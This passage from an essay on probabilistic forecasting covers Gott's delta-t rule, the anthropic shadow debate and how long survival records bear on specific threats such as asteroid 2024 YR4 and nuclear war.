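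Caves's most striking example closely resembles the prisoner's case. Kidnappers tell a captive that they will start a timer at some point in the next day and that poison gas will fill his room thirty minutes later. They drug him, and he wakes to find that the timer has been running for twenty minutes. The delta-t formula gives a 95% chance that the gas will come between 31 seconds and 13 hours from now, and a two-thirds chance that he has at least ten minutes left. But he knows that he has exactly ten, because he can subtract the twenty minutes on the timer from the total of thirty. If the timer had been ticking with no display, he could reasonably have thought he was equally likely to be at any point in the thirty minutes.

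To test how far Gott trusted his own rule, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his physics department. Six were over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long. Caves (2008), a sequel also titled *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that Gott refused the bets and that all six dogs had died before reaching twice their age at the time of the offer. Gott replied that the formula should work for a random dog or for all 24 together, but not for a group chosen because its members are old. That is a reasonable defence of his success rate, but it doesn't help a person who wants to know about one old dog, or a prisoner who wants to know about the last morning of his sentence.

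Monton and Kierland think that Caves is attacking a claim Gott never made. Someone who walks past a colleague's class and knows when it ends would be silly to use the delta-t formula, and they point out that Gott himself prefers real data on lifetimes when there are any. They defend a more modest idea with the example of a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two, one that has been shooting for ten minutes and another that has been shooting for years. It seems reasonable to expect the second to continue for longer. Monton and Kierland call this a "Gott-like shift". They also accept "anti-Gott-like" shifts, in which greater age means less time left, as it does for adult humans. The direction of the shift depends on the prior.

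Monton and Kierland are closer to Caves on this point than they make it sound. He accepts the delta-t formula for a thing with no identifiable time scale. In his equation, w(T) is then proportional to 1/T², which gives the same forecasts as Gott's version. Monton and Kierland reply to his shop-style correction that Gott's prior can be read as covering only things already in progress, which would build the correction in from the start. The two sides still disagree about how often anyone is ignorant enough to start from such a prior. Caves thinks almost everything Gott discusses has an obvious time scale, such as a human lifetime or a performer's career. Monton and Kierland think a rough version of the prior is often reasonable. On either view, the prisoner can't use the formula, because the judge has given him a time scale.

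### What a known date changes

In the urn model behind Laplace's rule, a known execution date amounts to a change of urn. On each of the first twenty-nine days, the prisoner draws from the urn he has used all his life, in which black balls stand for deaths from fevers and accidents. On the thirtieth, he draws from an urn in which most of the balls are black. He can't learn anything about the new urn from the thousands of white balls he drew from the old one. He can still use the rule if he changes the *reference class*, the set of past cases to which he compares his own, from his mornings to the judge's sentences. Suppose the judge has sentenced twenty other people to hang on a set date and all twenty were hanged. Laplace's rule then gives the prisoner's sentence a 1 in 22 chance of failing, so he has about a 95% chance of being hanged.

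The delta-t argument assumes that now is a random moment between the sentence and the hanging. A prisoner who knows the date of his hanging can't assume this, because he knows what fraction of that time has passed. Bostrom gives the example of a member of a gang that plans to blow up Stonehenge. The man has the detonators, the explosives are in the truck, and his confederates will pick him up at eleven tonight. Because Stonehenge is so old, the formula gives it a 97.5% chance of lasting at least another century, but he knows about the plot and should give it a much lower chance.

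Gott used a known deadline to improve a forecast. When his paper came out in 1993, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the formula predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. Adding the constitutional term limit, the dates on which terms end and the records of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days later. Gott compares the two forecasts to a weak telescope and a stronger one that finds the same star in a smaller patch of sky. The comparison fits Clinton because the narrow range lies inside the wide one, but it doesn't fit a forty-year-old who is to hang tomorrow. The formula has a 2.5% chance of setting its lower limit too high, and he already has strong evidence that it has done so in his case.

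Scheduled dates can also make a long future more likely. John Quiggin's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007) criticizes Gott's forecast for human spaceflight, pointing out that space agencies have missions scheduled for years ahead, which makes an early end much less likely than Gott's formula implies. Such dates are relevant to a forecast if they provide information beyond the length of past survival.

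The Lindy effect depends on whether the danger was present during the period survived. Bridges that have stood for thirty years are mostly sturdy because most flimsy ones fell before then. But if hangings take place only on the thirtieth, a prisoner's survival until that morning doesn't show whether the sentence will be carried out. Ord gives a related warning about using the effect to forecast very long lifetimes, since some new phenomenon may cut them short.

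The old record is still useful if whatever protected something in the past would also protect it from the new danger. Suppose the first fifty-tonne lorry is due to cross one of the bridges on the thirtieth. The bridge has never carried such a load, but its thirty years of standing are evidence that it is one of the sturdy ones, which are more likely to hold. The prisoner's forty years of survival are evidence of a strong heart and a good immune system, but neither protects against hanging.

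## Whether survivors can learn anything from having survived

After fifteen days, the prisoner with an unknown date has lowered his belief in the sentence from 90% to 82%. A warder watching him would do the same. But some people would tell the prisoner to stay at 90%. They would argue that he can't learn anything from finding himself alive, because if he had been hanged, he would not be there to check.

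The dispute over whether survivors can learn anything from having survived is about an *observation selection effect*, a distortion that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. The dispute matters only when the threat could already have struck. It is easy to confuse with the argument about the known date, in which even the warder learns nothing from the prisoner surviving another morning.

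### The Cold War as evidence

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine, the B-59, as a warning to surface. Two of the submarine's three senior officers thought a full attack had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. The third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused, and the submarine surfaced and went home. Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?* recounts the incident and quotes Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, who attributed the crisis's peaceful end to "plain dumb luck".

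According to *we live in the luckiest timeline*, the fact that nobody started a nuclear war doesn't show that the Cold War was less dangerous than it looked, or even how well governments handle such crises, because anyone alive today was more or less bound to find that humanity had survived. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* extends this reasoning to every past global threat that would have left far fewer people alive had it happened.

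Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, takes the opposite view. He asked seven people at or around an effective altruism conference whether surviving the Cold War was evidence that it had been less dangerous, and five gave what he considers the wrong answer. His own answer is yes, by Bayes' theorem:

P(safe | survival) = P(safe) × P(survival | safe) / P(survival)

A safe Cold War is defined as one that humanity had a better than average chance of surviving. P(survival | safe) is therefore larger than P(survival), so survival raises the probability that the Cold War was safe. Armstrong thinks people go wrong by starting from the true statement that anyone discussing the Cold War must have survived it, however dangerous it was. That statement gives the probability of survival given the discussion, but the question was how probable danger is given survival. One of his readers adds that a person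 who already knows she survived can't learn it again, so to see what her survival shows, she has to compare her present belief with the one she would have held without that knowledge. Armstrong has since marked the rest of his post, a general theory of such problems, as obsolete, but not this argument.

Having survived is useful but limited evidence about the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war has been constant since the missile crisis, and someone starts out thinking that 5%, 1% and 0.1% are equally likely. The chance of 64 years without a nuclear war is about 4% at the highest rate, 53% at the middle one and 94% at the lowest. After those 64 years, she should give the highest rate a probability of 2.5%, the middle one 35% and the lowest 62.5%. Her estimate of next year's risk falls from 2% to about 0.5%. Survival nearly rules out a risk of 5% a year, but it is weak evidence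 against 1%.

Nuclear war is also an awkward example for people who dismiss survival as evidence, because it would probably leave some people alive to remember it. Suppose a war would kill nine people in ten, and compare a 90% chance of war with a 10% chance. Of a hundred worlds with the higher risk, ninety would have wars, leaving as many survivors as there are people in nine peaceful worlds. The other ten worlds would be peaceful, so about 53% of the people alive afterwards would look back on a peaceful past. With the lower risk, about 99% would. So even someone who counts only the living should treat a peaceful past as evidence for the lower risk, though the likelihood ratio is less than two instead of nine.

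### The anthropic shadow

The more serious case for dismissing survival as evidence comes from work on natural disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered events that could destroy the Earth, such as a microscopic black hole or a breakdown of the vacuum. They warned that earlier estimates gave "a false sense of security" by relying on the planet's long survival. If intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to appear, they will always find that their planet has survived at least that long, even if disasters sterilise the average cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years.

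Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that this selection could not distort, and chose the date of the Earth's formation. If sterilising disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early enough for observers to evolve before a disaster struck. The Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the big bang. They concluded from this, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters strike at most once in a billion years.

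Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave the argument its name, the *anthropic shadow*. They used the term for histories that nobody could observe, but it now usually means the alleged result that survivors underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented their own existence. In an example that Thomas quotes from their paper, a supervolcano has an even chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. Out of a thousand such planets, 500 have no eruption in a given period, 50 have one and survive, and 450 die. Only 50 of the 550 surviving planets have an eruption in their record for that period, so their inhabitants would put the risk at 1/11 when it was 1/2. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and his colleagues thought people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

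Selection could also make the past look too dangerous. According to *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), if catastrophes help to drive evolution, any intelligent species will find enough of them in its past to have driven its own evolution. That would be true even if such catastrophes were much rarer on average than the Earth's record suggests.

### Thomas's reply

Thomas accepts that survivors on a planet with a risk of 1/2 would typically see eruptions in only one period out of eleven. But that calculation assumes the risk is known, and survivors have to infer it from what they have seen.

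Thomas imagines an Earthling called Jack, who knows how often eruptions are fatal and wants to know how often they happen. To put numbers on this, suppose that Jack's record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, which spared life. He compares a risk of 1/2 per period with a risk of 1/11. The evidence comes in two parts:

- **Life survived all eleven periods.** The chance of this is 0.14% if the risk is 1/2 and 39% if it is 1/11, which favours the lower risk by about 280 to 1.
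- **The surviving planet had exactly one eruption.** Among planets that survive, the chance of this is 39% if the risk is 1/2 and 10% if it is 1/11, which favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1.

Together they favour the lower risk by about 72 to 1. Jack would get the same figure by counting one eruption in eleven periods and ignoring survival. Once he knows that there was one eruption, the chance that it spared life is one in ten whichever risk is correct, so survival adds no evidence about the risk. Thomas compares this to a man who flips a coin while his dog watches. The dog sometimes barks at heads and never at tails. If the dog is silent, that suggests there were few heads, but a man who has already counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the silence.

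Thomas argues that believers in the anthropic shadow look at the second part of the evidence and neglect the first. A longer record strengthens both parts, and together they make Jack more confident that the true risk is close to the observed one. If every eruption were fatal, his record would contain none. The true risk would probably be a little above zero, but only in the sense that a coin that has landed tails a thousand times probably has some chance of landing heads.

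Selection does mislead people in some cases, including one Thomas describes. David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet, because he could have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and all ten had reached a hundred, the result would be impressive. In both versions he observes ten centenarians who haven't had fatal heart attacks, but he chose them in different ways.

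To decide which version is closer to Jack's position, Thomas adds an observer on Mars. Jill comes from a line of Martians who face no danger of extinction, and she studies the Earth's history. She would have been alive to record a fatal eruption if there had been one, so her own survival can't distort her estimate. She should treat the eruptions like coin flips and conclude that the true risk is close to the observed one.

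Jack and Jill can share almost all their evidence. Each can know how eruptions work, what has happened on Earth, that Jack and Jill both exist, and "I am Jack or Jill". The only relevant thing Jack then knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". This should change his estimate of the volcanic risk only if it is more probable at some levels of risk than at others. But at every level of risk, the shared evidence leaves the same two possibilities, Jack or Jill, and Thomas sees no reason to favour either. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and Jack should agree with Jill.

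Someone might object that Jack, unlike Jill, could know without looking that no eruption had been fatal. Thomas replies that Jack first has to learn that he is an Earthling and that Earthlings have lasted this long. Until then, for all he knows, he could be Jill. Similarly, the prisoner and his warder agree about how the judge chose the date and what has happened since, so they should agree about what to expect at the next noon.

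Thomas applies this to an estimate of humanity's background risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019). They found that 200,000 years of human survival favours an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year over one of about 1 in 14,000 by a factor of a million. They then corrected for the possibility that a species might need a very long time to produce members who can study its past. In the extreme case, if this takes the whole 200,000 years, the correction makes the long survival uninformative. Thomas points out that the correction assumes humans survived long enough to become observers, which is itself strong evidence of a low risk. Including this evidence restores the original factor of a million.

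The correction in Tegmark and Bostrom's paper makes less difference. At 95% confidence, their method implies that sterilising disasters are on average at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas calculates that the figure could have been about 4.5 billion if they had simply used the fact that no such disaster has happened since the big bang.

### Counting observers

Thomas expects one step in his argument to be controversial. He treats eruptions like coin flips even though eruptions, unlike most coin flips, affect how many people will ever live. Philosophers disagree about how a person should take the number of observers into account, and two rules dominate the debate.

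If she accepts the *self-sampling assumption*, she reasons as if she were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. If she accepts the *self-indication assumption*, she reasons as if she were picked at random from all the observers who might exist, with more weight on those in more probable worlds. The second assumption makes a theory more probable if it implies that there are more observers.

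In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter called Trammell tested both rules on a small example. A world lasts at most two years, with one observer in each year. The risk of extinction at the end of the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, and both are equally likely beforehand. An observer finds herself in year two. If she treats survival like any other evidence, her belief in the higher risk should be

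(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 9/10) = 5/14, or about 36%

Under self-sampling, she first calculates the probability that she would be the observer in year two. With the higher risk, the world has a 1/2 chance of reaching that year, and if it does, she has a 1/2 chance of being the second observer instead of the first, so the probability is 1/4. With the lower risk, it is 9/10 × 1/2, or 9/20. Since the two risks started out equally likely, she now gives the higher one a probability of (1/4) / (1/4 + 9/20), which is again 5/14.

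Under self-indication, she starts by favouring the lower risk, because it leads to an average of 1.9 observers instead of 1.5. Before she knows which year it is, she therefore gives the higher risk a probability of 15/34, or 44%. A third of the expected observers live in year two if the risk is high, and 9/19 of them do if it is low. When she learns that it is year two, she multiplies to get 5/34 for the higher risk and 9/34 for the lower, so the probability of the higher risk is again 5/14.

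Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, gave an example in which self-sampling and self-indication disagree slightly. He imagined two planets that share the same unknown risk, each lasting up to two years. An observer in year two on one of them should put the probability of the higher risk at 0.385 under self-sampling and 0.357 under self-indication. If the risk is low, the other planet has probably survived too, which adds one more person the self-sampling observer might have been. She is then slightly less likely to be this particular person, so her survival is slightly weaker evidence for the lower risk.

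The table gives the belief in the higher risk at each stage.

| What the observer knows | One planet, self-sampling | One planet, self-indication | Two planets, self-sampling | Two planets, self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not which year it is | 50% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| It is year one | 58% | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| It is year two | 36% | 36% | 38.5% | 35.7% |

Trammell argued that the 38.5% comes from a small version of the doomsday argument, although it looks like an anthropic shadow. In year one, the self-sampling observer already thinks the higher risk more likely, because it makes a larger share of all observers live in year one. Reaching year two weakens this argument but doesn't remove it, since she still doesn't know what happened on the other planet. Her belief in the higher risk falls more between the two years than it does under self-indication, whereas an anthropic shadow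 would make it fall less or not at all.

Finnveden found this reply convincing. He had already doubted the effect could be large, since it shrinks if the universe contains many other observers whose number doesn't depend on the catastrophe. It disappears if each planet has a separate chance of being the dangerous kind.

A third rule would produce the full shadow. It would fix the year as year two, then consider only worlds with an observer in that year and leave their original probabilities unchanged, so the belief in the higher risk would stay at 50%. Trammell did not think anyone held this view. Toby Crisford, who had criticised the anthropic shadow in an earlier post, said in the same discussion that he had tried to rescue it by supposing that there are many inhabited worlds. He found that this worked only if a person counted herself among an oddly narrow group of observers that was hard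 to define.

The blogger Scott Alexander asked why selection should explain some facts about the Earth but not others. Perhaps 99.9% of planets can't support life, yet nobody should be surprised to live on one that can. Trammell answered that the Earth's history is poor evidence about planets in general, but increasingly strong evidence that this planet is safe, rather than a dangerous one that has been lucky so far.

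How convincing that is depends on how common safe planets were to begin with. Suppose that, out of a million planets, 1,000 are safe and 900 of those survive. If the dangerous planets have a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving, only about ten of them do, and a survivor can be almost certain that her planet is safe. If their chance is 1 in 1,000, about 999 survive, and more than half of all survivors live on dangerous planets and were merely lucky.

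This is probably the best way to understand Turchin, who defended the shadow after both papers had appeared. He takes Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one disaster per billion years as an example of the self-indication argument, since regions with few disasters contain more observers. But he says the argument does not work for the Earth's habitability. If stable climates are extremely rare, the Earth's climate could be fragile despite its long history. Even so, survival in the second example raised the probability of a safe planet from 0.1% to 47%. The remaining danger comes from the low starting probability, and Jill on Mars would worry about it just as much.

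### When survival can change a decision

A prisoner can improve his chances of staying alive by learning from having survived so far. Suppose a jailer has two bags of ten balls, one with one black ball and nine white, the other with nine black and one white. The prisoner picks a bag at random and must draw twice, and a black ball on either draw means death. He draws a white ball, puts it back, and may switch bags before drawing again. Prisoners who always keep the same bag have a 41% chance of surviving both draws, while those who always switch have a 9% chance. If he could learn nothing from surviving the first draw, he would have no reason to prefer either bag for the second.

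Will Howard raised a subtler objection in the discussion of Thomas's paper. In his example, a player draws repeatedly from a jar, and a red ball ends the game. After many rounds, he can choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of losing. Anyone who gets this far has seen no red balls, so he will think another draw is safer and take it, even if a fifth of the balls are red. Howard thought this made the survivors' evidence systematically misleading. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game and finding that ordinary updating gave the best results. His example had fixed the share of red balls at 20%, but a player does not know what is in his jar. Across all the jars he might have, most of those he would survive for many rounds contain very few red balls.

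In some situations, though, a survivor learns something and still can't use it. Suppose a woman can walk to work across a frozen lake or take a longer road. She thinks the ice's daily chance of breaking is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, so her first crossing carries a risk of about 5%. If she accepts risks of up to 6%, she crosses, and every safe crossing gives her more reason to continue, so what she learns never changes her route. If she accepts only 2%, she takes the road and learns nothing about the ice.

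But if her employer makes her cross twenty times before she gets a choice, her estimate of the risk falls to 1.2%. She would then choose the lake, although she would have refused it at the start. People born after the Cold War began are in a similar position with nuclear weapons. They never agreed to the early risks, but they can still use the outcome when deciding what to do next.

Safe crossings can only make the woman more confident. To learn that the ice is thinner than she thought, she needs a warning that doesn't drown her, such as a crack that spreads under her feet and then stops. The quarrel aboard the B-59 was such a warning. It showed how close an officer could come to firing a nuclear weapon by mistake, and survivors could learn about it because the torpedo wasn't fired. The peaceful outcome doesn't prove Acheson wrong about luck, because even if the missile crisis had carried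 an even chance of war, getting through it would have been no more surprising than a coin landing heads.

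## Combining a long survival record with evidence of a particular threat

Claim (b) was that the prisoner can ignore his survival record when he judges the threat. To see how far that is true, suppose astronomers find an asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity and give it a 3% chance of hitting the Earth next year. Humanity's survival record suggests that the risk of extinction in any one year is tiny. The two figures measure different dangers, so they have to be added together. It would be a mistake to treat them as two estimates of the same risk, and then trust the record because it is so long or settle on a figure in between.

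### Background risk plus the specific threat

If the two dangers are independent, then

total risk = b + s − (b × s)

where b is the background risk for the year and s is the risk from the specific threat. Subtracting b × s avoids double-counting the cases in which both would have struck, and it hardly matters when the risks are small.

Suppose the survival record shows that the background risk is at most 1 in 87,000 a year, or 0.00115%. With the asteroid, the total is at most

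0.00115% + 3% − 0.00003% ≈ 3.0011%

The background risk adds about 0.001 percentage points. Ignoring the survival record therefore gives practically the same answer, which is why (b) can look right. But it would be a serious mistake to use the record to lower the 3%, because having survived plagues and ice ages is no evidence about where this asteroid will be next year.

The asteroid would still account for most of the total even if people had strong doubts about the astronomers. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a one in ten chance that their method works, and that otherwise the asteroid is harmless. The threat then adds 0.3%, which is about 260 times the background. The background would be the larger term only if he put the chance that the method works below 1 in 2,600. If the astronomers had instead given the asteroid one chance in ten million, the limit on the background would be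 more than a hundred times larger than the threat, and the total would depend almost entirely on the survival record.

The record limits b. It limits s only where the new threat works through causes that people have already survived.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall give the figure of 1 in 87,000 in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They assume that humanity's extinction rate from natural causes is a constant μ per year, which fits the fossil record of many other species reasonably well. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years.

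At a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, surviving that long would have been almost certain, so they use this rate as a baseline. They then ask how high the rate would have to be for the same survival to be a million times less likely:

e^(−200,000 × μ) = 1/1,000,000

μ = 13.8 / 200,000 = 0.000069

This is about 1 in 14,000 a year, and they consider it nearly certain that the true rate is lower. If the limit is instead the rate that makes survival ten times less likely, the 13.8 becomes 2.3 and the limit falls to 1 in 87,000 a year. They call the true rate "likely" to be below this. A likelihood ratio of ten is useful evidence, but someone who began by thinking rates of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 100 million equally likely would still give 1 in 87,000 a 9% chance.

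A longer record lowers the limit in proportion. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and counting from its beginning gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 instead of 1 in 87,000. Using the longer record is justified only if our distant ancestors faced much the same dangers as we do.

### Dangers that were not there before

Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues exclude risks that humans have created, because their limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over the whole period. The limit still holds if medicine and farming have made people safer, since the true risk would then be even further below it. But the risk from a danger that arrived recently could far exceed the limit.

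Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 of those 200,000 years. The same calculation with 81 years gives 2.3/81, or about 1 in 35 a year. Surviving the nuclear age is therefore ten-to-one evidence against a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 35, but much weaker evidence against a risk of 1 in 1,000. To show how large the risk might have been, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one such war in a thousand would end humanity, his lower figure implies a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times their most cautious limit. Both inputs are guesses, but surviving 200,000 years without nuclear weapons is no reason to reject them.

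The Neanderthals show that a long survival record can be a very poor guide to a new threat. Their line split from ours about 588,000 years ago, and they disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago. Near the end, a Neanderthal statistician could have inferred from some 550,000 years of survival that the yearly risk of extinction was below about 1 in 240,000. That estimate would have been sound for familiar threats such as cold, hunger and cave bears. But *Homo sapiens* was spreading into Neanderthal territory, and competition from our ancestors probably contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction.

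Some dangers are partly old and partly new. A disease that would once have died out in a single valley can now spread by plane, and a government might mistake the explosion of a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The long survival record still helps in assessing these dangers. Suppose someone claims that natural diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year. For that to be true, modern conditions must have made them at least 14 times more dangerous than the record allows, or 870 times on the strictest limit, and whoever makes the claim needs to explain how. Air travel might explain part of the increase, but vaccines and hospitals reduce the risk.

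### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, which is big enough to devastate a city but not to threaten the human species. Monitoring centres quickly found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The table shows NASA's successive estimates, taken from *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and the agency's other announcements and orbit calculations.

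| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon | New measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | | A month of observations around the world |
| 9 February 2025 | 2.2% | | More observations with larger telescopes |
| 15 February 2025 | 2.2% | | None, because of the full moon |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | | Observations resume |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% | One more night |
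| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% | One more night |
| Late February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% | Several more nights |
| April 2025 | 0% | 3.8% | Last observations from the ground |
| June 2025 | 0% | 4.3% | One observation by the Webb space telescope |
| March 2026 | 0% | 0% | Two more Webb observations |

Days passing without an impact did not change these figures. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that moonlight prevented any new observations between 9 and 15 February. The estimate was 2.2% at the start and end of that period, and it changed only slightly in between as observers sent in earlier measurements. The risk to the Moon is an even clearer example. After the Webb observation of May 2025, the asteroid was too far away to observe, and NASA expected no more data until 2028. The estimated chance of a lunar impact stayed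 at 4.3% through the rest of the year.

Astronomers then found two short periods in February 2026 when Webb might be able to detect the asteroid. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the encounter by where the asteroid will cross a plane drawn through the Earth. Along one axis of that plane, the old measurements put the crossing point at 269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. A crossing between 257,870 and 260,500 km would mean a collision with the Moon. About 4% of a bell curve with that centre and standard deviation lies in this range, which is where the 4% risk came from. The new measurements moved the central estimate to 280,610 km and cut the standard deviation to 720 km. The collision range was now about 28 standard deviations away, which ruled out a collision. NASA (2026) stressed that the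 asteroid's path had not changed, and astronomers only knew it more precisely.

The risk to the Earth rose before it fell, for a reason that ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls well understood. If the places where the asteroid could be at the moment of the encounter are a row of a hundred squares, and the Earth is on one of them, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better measurements rule out 67 squares but not the Earth's, the chance rises to 3%. The next round of measurements will probably rule out the Earth's square too, and the chance then drops to zero. Similarly, the prisoner with an unknown date faced a higher risk at the next noon as he ruled out the earlier dates.

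A 3% chance already means that the figure will fall to zero 97 times in 100. Lowering the estimate because such figures nearly always fall to zero counts the same fact twice.

Apophis, a much larger asteroid, came close to the same level of risk in late 2004, with an almost 3% chance of impact 25 years later. Within days, astronomers found archived images of Apophis from three months before its discovery, which were enough to rule out that impact.

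Astronomers use the Palermo scale to compare a specific threat with the background risk. At its peak, the risk from the asteroid 2024 YR4 was about two thirds of the background risk from all asteroids of at least its size over the years until 2032. That implies a background of roughly 4.7%, so the total chance of such an impact somewhere on Earth was a little under 8%. Bodies of this size hit the planet fairly often, and one probably flattened a forest at Tunguska in Siberia in 1908. Neither the specific threat nor the background is small enough to ignore here, whereas the background risk of extinction is tiny.

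### The Dice Room

People can calculate the risk from an asteroid because they know the mechanism behind it. The Dice Room thought experiment seems to show that even calculating from a known mechanism can give the wrong answer. A madman kidnaps groups of people, each ten times as large as the one before, until he rolls two ones and murders the latest group. The dice give every captive a 1 in 36 chance of dying, but 90% of all captives die, so a captive who doesn't know his round might put his risk at 90%.

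*Doomsday and the Dice Room Murders* (2015) traces the puzzle to the philosopher John Leslie, by way of a book by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and proves that the captive's chance of dying is 1 in 36. The proof considers each round the captive might be in. His chance of dying is 1 in 36 in every round, so his overall chance is also 1 in 36, however likely he is to be in each one.

The argument from the share of victims goes wrong because it includes only games that end in murder. To check this in a small version, suppose that only 110 people exist, enough for a group of ten and a group of a hundred, and that the madman plays 1,296 separate games.

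- In 36 games he murders the first group, so 360 people die.
- In 35 games he releases the first group and murders the second, so 3,500 die.
- In the other 1,225 games he runs out of people and everyone goes home.

Across all the games, the madman kidnaps 138,960 people and murders 3,860, which is exactly 1 in 36. In the 71 games that end in murder, he kidnaps 4,210 people and murders 3,860 of them, or 92%. Both figures are correct, but they suit people with different information. A woman who reads in the newspaper that the madman has killed his last group, and who knows only that he had kidnapped her brother at some point, should think her brother was probably murdered. Her brother did not have that news while he waited for the dice, so the right figure for him was 1 in 36.

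Adding more groups doesn't justify the 90% figure. In a finite population, there is always a chance that the madman runs out of people first, and those games end with the largest group going free. An endless supply of people doesn't help either, because the captive's chance of belonging to each group would have to be ten times his chance of belonging to the one before, and an endless series of such chances can't add up to 100%.

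The puzzle is a metaphor for human extinction, in which each group stands for a generation and the dice for the dangers it faces. The argument from the share of victims would then suggest that the end is near, since most people who ever live would live in the last few generations. But if we know the hazard, we should neither raise our estimate of it because of this argument nor lower it because of past survival. A captive who hears that the madman has already released five groups still has a 1 in 36 chance of being killed if the dice are fair. If he suspects that the dice are loaded, he no longer knows the odds, and the five releases become evidence about how the dice are loaded.

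### When the record can be set aside

Someone judging a specific threat can ignore the survival record if the threat is new, could not have struck earlier, and is supported by evidence independent of that record. The prisoner's hanging, scheduled for a particular date, meets all three conditions, but many real threats fail at least one.

Whether a threat is new depends on how it would do its damage. When people worried that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions in nature for billions of years. The planet's long survival was therefore relevant, even though the machine was new. A new threat may also have already had time to cause a disaster. Nuclear weapons, for example, were invented 81 years ago, and our survival since then is a short record of its own.

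The condition about independent evidence is easier to overlook. Suppose an engineer warns a town that the dam above it has a 30% chance of bursting in the next big flood. Her estimate depends on the strength of the concrete, which she assumes has not changed. The dam has held through ten big floods. If each had carried a 30% risk, the chance of it surviving all ten would have been under 3%, so its record is strong evidence that she is wrong about the concrete. If she had found a fresh crack after the last flood, that record would be much weaker evidence against her warning.

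Strictly speaking, an asteroid fails the first condition, because impacts are one of the oldest dangers. This made no practical difference with 2024 YR4. A record of past impacts shows how often such asteroids arrive, but telescopes had already found this one and measured its path.

### How much people can survive

Even a new threat can have an old part, because it has to happen and then it has to kill everyone:

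s = chance that the event happens × chance that it kills everyone if it does

The prisoner can treat whether he will be hanged and whether he will die from it as one question, since a hanging kills the person hanged. Catastrophes vary much more in how deadly they are. The survival record may be no evidence about whether a catastrophe will happen and still be good evidence about whether people would survive it.

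The largest volcanic eruption of the past two million years took place about 74,000 years ago at Toba, in what is now Indonesia. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out our ancestors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that this is disputed and give reasons to doubt it. Communities in South Africa did well both before and after the eruption, and some climate records from East Africa show no severe volcanic winter, though a brief one might not appear in them. Most of the other great apes, which had no technology, show no sign of a collapse in numbers at the time. Evidence from other species is especially useful because humans would be here to study it whether or not those species had suffered. It suggests that humanity did not need extraordinary luck to survive Toba.

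Smaller but still enormous eruptions, which throw out at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock and ash, happen about once every 17,000 years on one recent estimate. *Homo sapiens* has therefore probably lived through about a dozen. If each had a one in five chance of ending the species, the chance of surviving all twelve would have been about 7%. So if volcanologists announced a 3% chance of such an eruption next year, the risk of extinction would be well under 3%, and probably far below the 0.6% that a one in five chance implies.

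This evidence also applies, more weakly, to some dangers that have never occurred. Smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war would block sunlight much as volcanic haze does. Small bands of people with stone tools have survived dark, cold years. Modern societies depend on harvests and trade, so billions might starve, but extinction requires that nobody survives anywhere. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that it would also require people to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

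The same paper warns that some possible catastrophes are too large for these advantages to save us, and that new technology may create more of them. Geographical spread protects people from a danger that is worst in one region or ends within a few years, but much less from one that follows them wherever they go. The Neanderthals were spread from Western Europe to Siberia and had survived several ice ages, but this helped them little against a competitor who could live in the same places.

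### Which past cases to count

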